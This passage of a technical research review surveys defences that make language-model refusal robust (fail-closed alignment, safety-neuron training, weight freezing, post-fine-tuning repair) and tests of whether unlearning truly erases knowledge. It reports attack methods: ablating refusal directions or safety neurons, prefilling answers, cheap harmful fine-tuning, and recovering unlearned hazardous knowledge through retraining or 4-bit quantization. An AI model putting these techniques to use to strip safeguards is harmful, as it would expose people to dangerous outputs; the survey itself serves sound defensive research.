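In a comparison version, each round of training blocked only the newest direction. This also produced several directions that could cause refusal when added to the activations, but they didn't serve as backups. Removing them one after another raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0% to 97%.

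The method created fewer than ten separate pathways. Only the first five of the ten directions were clearly active on harmful requests, while the other five had activations near zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture.

Jailbreaks weakened all five active directions by 10% to 58%, so the directions do not fail independently. But two types of jailbreak weakened the first two directions by more than half and the next three by only 25% to 45%, which left some directions active enough to support refusal.

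The backups also have limits. Coalson and Hong found new refusal directions in the trained models and removed those instead. The models then answered 2.5% of harmful requests on average, but removing one direction raised the figure to 17% in Llama3-8B. Attackers who could choose the opening words of the same model's answer still succeeded more than 83% of the time.

An attacker with the weights could also still get harmful answers by removing safety neurons, but doing so reduced the accuracy of models trained with fail-closed alignment more than that of most of the original models. Three of the four original models in this test complied with at least 85% of harmful requests after losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tests. The models trained with fail-closed alignment lost about 19% before any of them reached that level.

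### Training a model to refuse without its safety neurons

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, apply a similar idea to neurons. They identify a model's safety neurons once, then gradually switch them off during training, starting with the most influential. Meanwhile, they train the rest of the model to prefer safe answers over harmful ones. At the end, they switch the original neurons back on, so the model has both its old mechanism and whatever it learned to use instead.

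They tested four models by removing neurons in two ways. Removal A selects neurons with the same method as the training does, and removal B uses a different one. A third test removes a single refusal direction. The scores for all three run from 0 to 1 and measure how specific and useful the model's answers to harmful requests are, so lower is safer. The last two columns are percentages:

| Model | Removal A | Removal B | Direction removed | Average success of ten prompt attacks | Harmless requests refused |
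|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6 → 13.2 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3 → 17.8 | 5 → 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1 → 33.0 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8 → 27.2 | 3 → 1 |

The method helped in every test of removal and prompt attacks, including attacks that the training had not targeted. But its effect varied considerably, and it left Llama-3.2-3B much less protected than Llama-3-8B. When the researchers tripled the number of neurons that removal A could take out, the scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

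Over-refusal barely changed, but the test had only 100 harmless requests, so each answer counts for one percentage point. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense rose or fell by less than four points. Scores on a truthfulness test rose by 9 to 14 points.

Extra safety training could have produced some of these gains even without switching neurons off. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko checked this with Gemma-2-2B, using removal A:

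| Training | Score after removal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| No neurons switched off | 0.52 |
| Random neurons switched off gradually | 0.50 |
| All safety neurons switched off from the start | 0.38 |
| Safety neurons switched off gradually | 0.23 |

Ordinary safety training accounts for a good part of the improvement. Switching off random neurons added almost nothing, so the choice of neurons mattered here, unlike in several of the earlier experiments with random controls. Switching off neurons at random probably leaves most of the existing mechanism working, so training puts little pressure on the model to develop another.

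The study shows that the finished models depend less on the original safety neurons and withstand several kinds of removal, but it doesn't measure how widely refusal is spread in them. It also excludes attackers who fine-tune the model to comply, which anyone with the weights could do.

A defence can resist prompt attacks but still be vulnerable to removal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful activations. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of prompt attacks to 16.1%, slightly better than Addition by Subtraction. It also reduced the score after removal A from 0.81 to 0.16, but it reduced the score after removal B only from 0.84 to 0.79. A developer who had tested only prompt attacks and removal A would have missed this weakness.

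### Protecting the old neurons or updating the list

SafeNeuron, another method from 2026, freezes the safety neurons during preference training instead of switching them off. This is meant to make the rest of the model learn its own way to refuse. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) compares SafeNeuron with a new method that blocks safety neurons during training and updates its list of those neurons every 200 steps. This is not the group that trained the weight-sparse networks.

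The table shows how often neuron removal led to harmful answers:

| Model | No defence | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 21% | 2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 81% | 28% | 2% |

SafeNeuron clearly helped, even in tests run by the developers of a competing method. It also kept the success rate of each of the five types of prompt attack at or below 10%.

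When Gao and colleagues replaced NeuronGuard's updated list with SafeNeuron's fixed one, the success rate of neuron removal on Llama rose from 4% to 29%. They argue that a fixed list goes out of date as refusal moves to other neurons. But Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that one fixed list was enough for their method. The two methods differ in many other ways, so it isn't clear when updating the list matters.

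Gao and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee, but it is weaker evidence than their experiments. If an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons with a probability of α, they put the chance that at least one attempt succeeds at

1 − (1 − α)^s

With 100 neurons and an α of 0.01, the attack has about a 63% chance of success. If the defence puts 80 of the neurons out of reach, the chance falls to 18%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. It also counts the attack as successful if a single neuron is exploited, whereas a model with backups should fail only when the attack disables every pathway. Finally, it treats the blocked neurons as out of reach, although the finished model uses them again.

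The tests of side effects are also limited. NeuronGuard lost between one and seven percentage points of accuracy across four tasks covering film reviews, news topics, grammar and mathematics. None of these tasks measures over-refusal.

### Few changed parameters, many pathways

These results are evidence against concentrated safety mechanisms, but not against sparse edits. The experiments varied how refusal works in the finished model, and none compared a sparse edit with a matched dense one. An edit that changes few parameters could still affect refusal through many parts of a model. The reinforcement learning updates described earlier changed few weights, but those weights were spread over nearly every matrix.

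In Fail-closed alignment, Coalson and Hong repeated their training on Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B with LoRA, which reduced the trained parameters to about 5% of the model's total. Jailbreak success and general accuracy stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of the results from full training. Compliance with harmless requests was higher than with full training, rising from 95.2% to 97.2% in Llama and from 86.1% to 94.4% in Gemma. They suggest that training fewer parameters may have limited the side effects.

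A model can therefore learn backup pathways from a fairly small number of trained parameters. But LoRA edits are low-rank, not sparse. NeuronGuard also uses LoRA, while Addition by Subtraction trains most of the model. These experiments don't show whether an edit that leaves 95% or 99% of the weights untouched could also create backup pathways.

Sparse edits can make a model refuse more often. Zhao and colleagues trained only the safety neurons of Llama-3-8B and reduced its score for harmful answers from 65.5 to 2.0. *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks* (2026) describes a method that trains only the neurons involved in particular jailbreaks. More than 90% of the resulting models' answers to a wide range of attacks were safe. Qi and colleagues' edit to 1% of a model's weights, described earlier, also greatly reduced jailbreak success.

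Training the existing safety neurons may only strengthen a mechanism that an attacker can still disable. Creating a backup requires also editing parameters outside that mechanism, even if this makes the edit less specific.

Researchers could test whether a sparse edit can create those backups by training one with the known pathways blocked and comparing it with a matched dense edit. They would then need to search each trained model for safety neurons again, since the old list might miss a new concentrated mechanism. If both models kept refusing after losing the same share of their neurons, sparsity would not have made refusal more fragile.

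## Whether a refusal edit survives further fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a safe model again to teach it a new subject or style. This can weaken refusal even when none of the new examples are harmful. Some researchers hope to prevent this weakening by freezing the weights that refusal depends on, which should be easier if there are few of them.

The experiments below test that kind of protection on models that mostly learned to refuse through ordinary alignment training. They don't compare a sparse safety edit with a matched dense one, so they can't show which would last longer.

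### Why harmless training weakens refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. (This is a different group from the one behind *Mechanistic Unlearning*.) The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4% after about 25 training updates. Extra safety training beforehand protected the model only partially. The rate for a version first trained on roughly 10,000 refusals rose from 0% to 59.6%.

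Nothing in this kind of data reinforces refusal, so training can weaken it without increasing the loss. Earlier research focused more on gradient conflict, in which some harmless examples move the weights in directions that undo safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this with the 100 Alpaca examples that had the least conflict. Unsafe answers still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples, which suggests that conflict can make the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

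Their explanation is that the model still recognises harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. When they decoded the activations after each layer, the signal for refusal words still grew through the network, but the signal for compliant words grew more. They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This second result is weak evidence that the damage is in the last layers, because the model computes its next word from those activations, and copying them would restore the refusal wherever the damage had occurred.

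The model was easy to repair, which is better evidence that it had kept most of what it needs to refuse. Training on 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

The fine-tuning was fairly harsh, though, and damaged more than refusal. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

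### Why freezing can fail

Freezing uses the same kind of mask as a sparse edit, but the mask marks weights that later training must not change. After a sparse safety edit, developers can freeze the weights it changed. Other weights can also affect refusal, however, so this may not be enough to preserve it.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a score is above zero, and the score is the sum of contributions from two paths through the network. One path contributes +2 and the other 0. An editor freezes the weights in the first path and trains the model on helpful answers, which moves the second path's contribution to −2. The score is now 0, so the model stops refusing even though the frozen weights haven't changed.

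The frozen path can also weaken, because freezing fixes its weights but not the activations that reach them. If its +2 comes from a weight of 2 multiplied by an input of 1, training in earlier layers could reduce the input to 0.5 and the contribution to +1. Training can create pathways that bypass refusal, as well as backup pathways for it.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for individual weights that matter for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions. Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer most harmful requests, while its average accuracy on general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. But freezing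 the highest-ranked safety weights did little to preserve the model's refusals during fine-tuning.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They hypothesize that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, which should need only a few components. They ranked whole neurons and attention channels by their importance for safety minus their importance for other tasks. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 1.3% of these units mattered mainly for safety, while about 71% of the model consisted of "complex units" that served both safety and other tasks. Li and Kim froze all the safety units, along with either the top complex units (6% of the model) or all the complex units.

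Both studies fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. Dolly, in the last two rows, is another collection of ordinary instructions:

| Study | Units frozen | Share frozen | Training data | Attack success, without → with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | 10% | 10 Alpaca examples | 53% → 52% |
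| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | 67% | 10 Alpaca examples | 53% → 23% |
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | 67% | 100 Alpaca examples | 94% → 89% |
| Li and Kim | Neurons and channels | 7% | Alpaca | 5.3% → 3.0% |
| Li and Kim | Neurons and channels | 72% | Alpaca | 5.3% → 2.1% |
| Li and Kim | Neurons and channels | 7% | Dolly | 11.9% → 3.7% |
| Li and Kim | Neurons and channels | 72% | Dolly | 11.9% → 2.9% |

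The two studies differ most in how much damage the training did without freezing. Attack success reached 94% in Wei and colleagues' study and 5.3% in the other, so Wei and colleagues tested freezing against much stronger drift. Both studies used the same model and drew their training data and harmful requests from the same sources. Differences in the learning rate or prompt format could explain the gap.

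In their test with only 10 training examples, freezing 67% of the weights cut attack success by more than half, which looks similar to Li and Kim's results. In both studies, then, freezing most of the model helped against mild drift. The results differed for small frozen sets, since freezing 10% did almost nothing in one study and freezing 7% helped considerably in the other. Freezing whole neurons might work better because a neuron with only a few frozen weights can still change through its other weights. But the strength of the drift also differed between the studies, so these results can't show whether it does.

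Li and Kim also compared their selection with the safety neurons that Zhao and colleagues identified, using HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful requests. Without freezing, training on Alpaca raised the rate of unsafe answers from 2.4% to 18.4%. Freezing Zhao and colleagues' original 0.4% of neurons limited the rate to 13.3%, enlarging that set to 6.3% limited it to 12.4%, and freezing Li and Kim's selection, at about 7%, limited it to 12.1%. Which units were frozen therefore made little difference on this test when the sets were similar in size, although Li and Kim's selection did better on the requests used in the table.

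Freezing was less effective in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After training on Dolly, the share of highly harmful answers rose from 3% to 37.2% without the method, 28.2% with the smaller frozen set and 23.6% with the larger one. These tests also froze the first 12 layers to save computation.

### Training only the least sensitive weights

Safety Preserving Adaptation, the method from Qi and colleagues described earlier, trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores. In the two-path example, this leaves few trainable weights that could move the second path to −2.

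Qi and colleagues tested three models on news classification, medical questions and school mathematics. After 1,000 training steps, attack success rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and by 1.7 to 2.0 points on a set of jailbreaks. The 1% limit they report therefore fits the HarmBench results better than the jailbreak results. Training a random 10% of weights raised attack success by 8.8 to 11.4 points on HarmBench and 15.3 to 17.8 points on the jailbreaks. Performance on the new tasks was about the same in both cases.

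The random control makes this the best evidence that choosing the right weights can protect refusal. But it supports freezing most of the model and making a sparse update for the new task, which doesn't require the safety mechanism itself to be small. The evidence is also limited to harmless training data.

### How training can curve back towards safety

Qi and colleagues measured how sensitive each weight was before fine-tuning began. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that such a measurement can mislead because training follows a curved path. Their argument requires that safety depend strongly on a few directions in parameter space, that the first step of fine-tuning almost avoid those directions, and that the curvature of the new task's loss then bend the path towards them.

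Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. After a short training time t, the change in the parameters is approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

If g has no component in a sensitive direction, the first term causes no movement there, but the second term still can.

Take a model with two parameters, x and y, both starting at zero. Only y matters for safety, and the loss for the new task is

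−x − 0.1xy

At the start, changing y has no effect on the loss, so the first step moves only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the loss, so training starts to move y too. Early on, x is about t and y is about 0.05t². If the damage to safety is 50y², it is 0.125 at time 1 and 2 at time 2, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove more generally that, when their three conditions hold, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time.

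The proof assumes that training can move in every direction. In the example, freezing y would keep it at zero however long training lasted. But a fixed mask can still fail, because the directions that matter for safety may change as the model moves. Suppose safety instead requires y to stay close to 0.05x². At the start, only y appears to matter. If y is frozen at 0 and x moves to 2, y is 0.2 away from its safe value, which causes the same damage as before. Preventing this would require recalculating the protected directions during training.

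The experiments support only part of the argument. Springer and colleagues found that safety was most sensitive to weight changes along a few directions. In full fine-tuning, datasets that made models more harmful generally moved the weights further along those directions, with one exception. The pattern was much less clear with LoRA. Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature term because it required too much computation. Their overlap measure compares only the weights before and after fine-tuning, so it can't distinguish training that moved in the sensitive directions from the start from training that curved into them later. Qi and colleagues' results also show that a mask calculated once can work well for at least 1,000 steps.

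### Protecting directions instead of weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits later training to a few directions in each matrix, but this alone doesn't reliably preserve refusal. When Guo and colleagues trained with LoRA, unsafe answers fell from 6.2% to 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples but rose to 44.8% after 5,000. Li and Kim cite results for Llama-2-7B-Chat in which LoRA caused more harmful answers than full fine-tuning.

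Other methods try to keep the update within directions associated with safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, which estimates those directions from the weight difference between an aligned model and its unaligned version. After fine-tuning, SafeLoRA projects the LoRA update onto them wherever the original and projected updates differ too much. A related method, AsFT, constrains each training step.

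These methods assume that the directions are specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They split the weight difference from alignment training into rank-one terms and kept the directions of the largest terms. Restricting updates to these directions rather than random ones preserved more of the benefit of a mathematics update, but also more of the harm of a harmful update.

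They then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Any training therefore seems to have a large effect along these directions, so a projection can't be relied on to separate harmful changes from useful ones.

### Repairing refusal afterwards

A developer can also repair refusal after fine-tuning, instead of protecting it during training. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Safety Continual Projection for Fine-Tuned Large Language Models without Retraining*, do this with a sparse mask and a projection. They select neurons important on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, taking more from layers about a third of the way through the model. They then project the matching parts of the LoRA update, again using the weight difference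 from alignment training.

The repair edited about 5% of the parameters. In a Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca, it reduced average harmfulness from 2.94 to 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, and attack success from 55% to 14%. SafeLoRA edited 10% of the parameters and reduced harmfulness to 1.55 and attack success to 30%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the repair reduced attack success only from 58% to 45% and lowered mathematics accuracy by one point. The sparser repair beat SafeLoRA in both cases, but the two methods also select and project weights differently, so sparsity may not be the reason.

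Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired models by training them for 10 passes on a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass system security checks. The table shows attack success:

| Model | Original | After training on 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

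The repair also worked after harmless fine-tuning and barely changed performance on the new tasks. Scores on MMLU and a conversation test changed little in the two models tested on them, but none of these tests measures over-refusal, an obvious risk of training repeatedly on a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the repair's efficiency to low rank. In each model they tested, 20 directions contained between 86% and 95% of the squared size of the gradient from the safety example. This is probably partly because the example is short, since each token adds at most one rank-one term to the gradient of a weight matrix. The strong overlap between the main directions for one example and those for the full set of safety examples is more informative. An edit built from only 20 directions also restored refusal, and its success doesn't depend on sparsity because the edit is low-rank but not sparse.

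### Harmless tuning and determined attackers

Both repairs require access to the model after fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for customers and runs them on its own servers has that access. It can also freeze weights during training, whatever data the customer supplies. These defenses matter because attacks through such services can be cheap. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning an OpenAI model on 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20, broke its safeguards.

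Zhang and colleagues tested their repair against deliberate attacks as well as harmless tuning. In one attack, the training data paired the exact question used in the repair with a harmful answer, and the repair still worked. But the attacker could not train the model again after the repair, and Zhang and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. The evidence for Safety Preserving Adaptation, Li and Kim's freezing and Han and colleagues' repair comes from fine-tuning on harmless data.

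None of these methods stops someone who downloads the weights from ignoring a mask, skipping the repair or fine-tuning the repaired model again. Whoever trains a downloadable model last therefore largely decides whether it refuses. The experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that refusal is easy to change in either direction, since 100 harmless examples were enough to remove most of it and 10 safety examples brought it back.

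## Whether sparse unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Unlike refusal training, unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. If it works, the model can regain that knowledge in later training only by learning it again from the beginning.

### How an answer can disappear while the knowledge stays

Suppose a model gives 1948 as the founding year of the World Health Organization whenever a score is above zero, and the neurons that store the fact contribute +3. An edit could erase the fact by reducing that contribution to 0, or suppress it by leaving those neurons alone and training others to contribute −4. Either way, the model stops giving the right year. If later training on another subject halves the suppressing neurons' contribution to −2, the score rises from −1 to +1 and the answer returns. If the edit had erased the fact, the score would still be 0.

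Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave this difference a formal definition. Imagine that the true founding year had been 1949. The original model would have learned 1949, and its weights would be slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the edited weights would look the same in both cases, apart from chance variation in training. In symbols,

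I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a language model, so researchers estimate it with tests.

### Relearning tests

The simplest test trains the edited model briefly on the forgotten material and measures how fast its score recovers. But this training may reteach the facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the model, and that current tests can both overstate and understate how well unlearning worked.

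To avoid re-teaching the tested facts, Deeb and Roger chose facts that give no clues about one another, such as the dates of separate historical events. They applied unlearning to all of them, then retrained the model on four-fifths and tested it on the rest. A model that had lost the facts could not work out the held-out answers, but one that had only learned to withhold them might start giving them again. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) similarly requires that the training text for "benign relearning" not directly reveal the tested answers.

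Deeb and Roger's main score was

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after retraining)

The study tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly while still predicting other text well. RMU disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, including those tested by WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous subjects, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other questions to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

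To check the retraining test, Deeb and Roger hid some facts on purpose. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to stop giving them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, although the birthdays were still in the first half. Retraining brought it back to 83%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining, so the high score didn't come from guessing.

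Failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger point out that an edit could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. They also found that two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35% on invented birthdays the model had learned through fine-tuning. A benchmark of facts taught by fine-tuning can therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

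Multiple-choice scores can also overstate how much knowledge has been recovered. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, classified only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers as genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text.

Probes are less useful here, partly because of the limits of sparse probes described earlier. They also read activations, so they can miss knowledge that is still in the weights but that the edited model no longer uses. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes find little knowledge in models edited with RMU, although jailbreaks can still extract it.

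### Neurons that suppress an answer

Real models also contain suppressing neurons like those in the founding-year example. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *Erase or Hide?*, using an attribution score like the one described earlier to estimate how much each neuron influences a forgotten answer. The score is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it opposes it. Erasing a fact should reduce the positive influences. In most of the unlearned models, the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank, which suggests that training had mainly added suppression.

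Yang and colleagues then developed SSIUU, which adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever negative influences change. This discourages the model from growing new suppressors. They unlearned facts about celebrities in Llama-3.2-3B and retrained the model on a small share of those facts or on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows its accuracy on other forgotten facts, which was 0% before retraining:

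| Unlearning method | After 10% of the forgotten facts | After 30% | After ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

NPO, which trains the model to disfavor the unwanted answers, did almost as well as SSIUU. In Qwen2.5-3B, SSIUU had a clearer advantage after retraining on 10% of the facts (4.8% vs. 23.3% for NPO), but its score rose to 29.4% after retraining on 30%. So the penalty helps but doesn't guarantee erasure.

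SSIUU limits the kind of change, but not how many weights change. A sparse edit could easily create suppressors too, since a few strong neurons might be enough to block an answer. A connection deleted by setting its weight to zero cannot itself suppress the answer, but deleting an input to a later neuron can change what that neuron does.

Suppression also explains why relearning some facts can restore others. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary unlearning creates one shared "inhibitor" for all the forgotten material, so removing it for one fact removes it for the rest. The paper's method is meant to create several inhibitors by unlearning one part of the material while preserving the others, then adding the next part to what is unlearned, and so on.

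The first test of layered unlearning was a small classification task with two groups of data, A and B. Retraining on B raised accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30% after layered unlearning. Retraining on A still raised accuracy on B to 96%, so the protection worked in only one direction. Layered unlearning also made a 7-billion-parameter language model more resistant to retraining, though less so when the retraining used ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions. Several inhibitors make hidden knowledge harder to recover, but the knowledge may still be there.

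### What rounding brings back

Rounding a model's weights can reveal hidden knowledge without further training. Rounding cannot teach the model a fact, so if an answer returns, the knowledge must have survived the edit.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that storing unlearned models at 4-bit precision tended to restore forgotten knowledge, while 8-bit models behaved much like the full-precision versions. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reported that, on a benchmark of news articles, unlearned models on average kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit rounding.

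*QUAIL* (2026) explains how this can happen. With N bits, simple rounding divides the range of weights into steps of size

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N

If the original and edited values of a weight round to the same number, rounding undoes the edit to that weight. Suppose the weights run from −0.1 to 0.1 and are evenly spread within each rounding step. At 4 bits, a step is 0.0125, so an edit that moves every weight by 0.0005 changes the stored value of 4% of them. At 8 bits, a step is about 0.0008, and the same edit changes 64%.

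A sparse edit could avoid this problem, but only if its changes are large. Setting a weight of 0.03 to zero moves it by 2.4 steps at 4 bits, so the change survives. A dense edit that moved each weight equally far would survive too, because survival depends on the size of each change and not on how many weights are edited.

### Pruning the weights that forgotten material uses

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen et al., August 2026) makes the most direct case that choosing the right weights can make unlearning last. Siddiqui et al. (2025) found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that the L2 distance between the original and unlearned weights helped predict resistance to relearning. Chen and colleagues argue in response that which weights move matters more than that distance.

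They give each weight two importance scores. The weight Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i. Let fⱼ be the typical size of input j on the material to forget, and rⱼ its typical size on the material to retain. The scores are

F = |Wᵢⱼ| × fⱼ / (rⱼ + ε)

R = |Wᵢⱼ| × rⱼ / (fⱼ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A large weight on an input that is active mainly on forgotten material has a high F and a low R. Suppose two weights are both 0.5. If the first has f = 4 and r = 0.5, its F is 4 and its R is about 0.06. If the second has f = 0.5 and r = 4, the scores are reversed.

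The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, or FRAG, compares these scores with the squared change to each weight, D:

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The cosine is high when the largest changes fall on the weights with the highest scores. In the example, changing only the first weight gives a gap of about 0.98, changing only the second gives −0.98, and changing both equally gives 0. Calculating FRAG requires only the two sets of weights and a few hundred text samples, not a relearning test.

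Forget-Retain Pruning uses the same scores to make an edit. For each output, it ranks the weights by

rank(F) − β rank(R) + λ rank(|W|)

and sets the highest-ranked ones to zero, usually 3% of the MLP weights. A larger β gives more protection to weights that the retained material uses. The last term favours large weights, so that deleting them has a real effect.

### Why retained material may leave the edit alone

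The gradient shows why training can change a weight only if the text activates its input, as Chen and colleagues argue. A layer computes output zᵢ by adding up Wᵢⱼxⱼ over its inputs, so the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) × xⱼ

If input j is zero on all the retained text, the gradient with respect to Wᵢⱼ is also zero, so training on that text alone cannot restore the weight once it has been deleted.

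However, real inputs are rarely zero on every piece of text, and training in earlier layers can change them. Chen and colleagues' relearning tests mostly used AdamW, a training method that scales each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weight with a small but nonzero gradient may therefore move almost as far as the others. The model could also relearn the material through weights that the edit didn't change. The argument is a reason to expect some resistance to relearning, but the amount has to be measured.

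### How well the pruned models resisted relearning

The main tests used TOFU, a set of facts about fictional authors that models learn through fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues measured extraction strength, which is close to 1 if the model can complete a forgotten answer from very little of it and close to 0 if it needs nearly all of it. Utility combines nine measures of performance on material the model should keep. The table shows averages for Llama-3.2-1B, with β set to 0.15 for Forget-Retain Pruning:

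| Method | Extraction before relearning | After retained material | After retained and forgotten material | Utility before relearning | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 | 0.498 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.75 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.77 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 | 0.486 | 120.6 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 | 0.494 | 81.4 |
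| Trained without the forgotten material | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 | – |

Both pruning methods gave better protection than the dense methods. Gradient difference, NPO and the two pruning methods had similar utility, so a difference in general damage can't explain the result. Forget-Retain Pruning protected only slightly better than Selective Pruning, an older method that removes whole neurons. The gap was larger in the 3-billion-parameter model, where extraction after the stronger test was 0.195 for Forget-Retain Pruning and 0.443 for Selective Pruning. However, Forget-Retain Pruning also had slightly lower utility there.

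Chen and colleagues then compared how well FRAG and distance predicted the rise in extraction strength during relearning. Across 30 edited models, the rank correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. Without the models edited by Forget-Retain Pruning, which was designed around FRAG, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10, so FRAG's success doesn't depend on that method. But dense edits all have FRAG scores near zero, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks them only coarsely. Much of the correlation could therefore come from separating pruned models from dense ones, which a count of changed weights would also do.

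### Sparsity, size and placement

These results can't isolate the effect of sparsity because the pruning edits differed from the dense edits in three ways. They changed fewer weights, placed the changes differently, and moved the weights more than 100 times as far, as the distance column shows. Any of the three could explain the difference in results.

Chen and colleagues matched some of these properties, but only between the two pruning methods. When both methods moved the model by about 120, extraction strength rose by 0.144 after Selective Pruning and by 0.049 after Forget-Retain Pruning. This suggests that placement matters, although the Forget-Retain model also had lower utility (0.366 versus 0.499). A separate comparison matched Forget-Retain Pruning and RMU on utility but not on distance moved, and the pruned models recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less.

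A dense edit that moved the weights much further appears in their tests on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had learned the material in pretraining, and retrained it only on retained text. The knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 0.25:

| Edit | Cybersecurity score | After relearning | MMLU | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
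| None | 0.583 | 0.581 | 0.788 | – |
| RMU | 0.479 | 0.552 | 0.782 | 26 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.515 | 0.513 | 0.764 | 464 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.429 | 0.417 | 0.668 | 443 |
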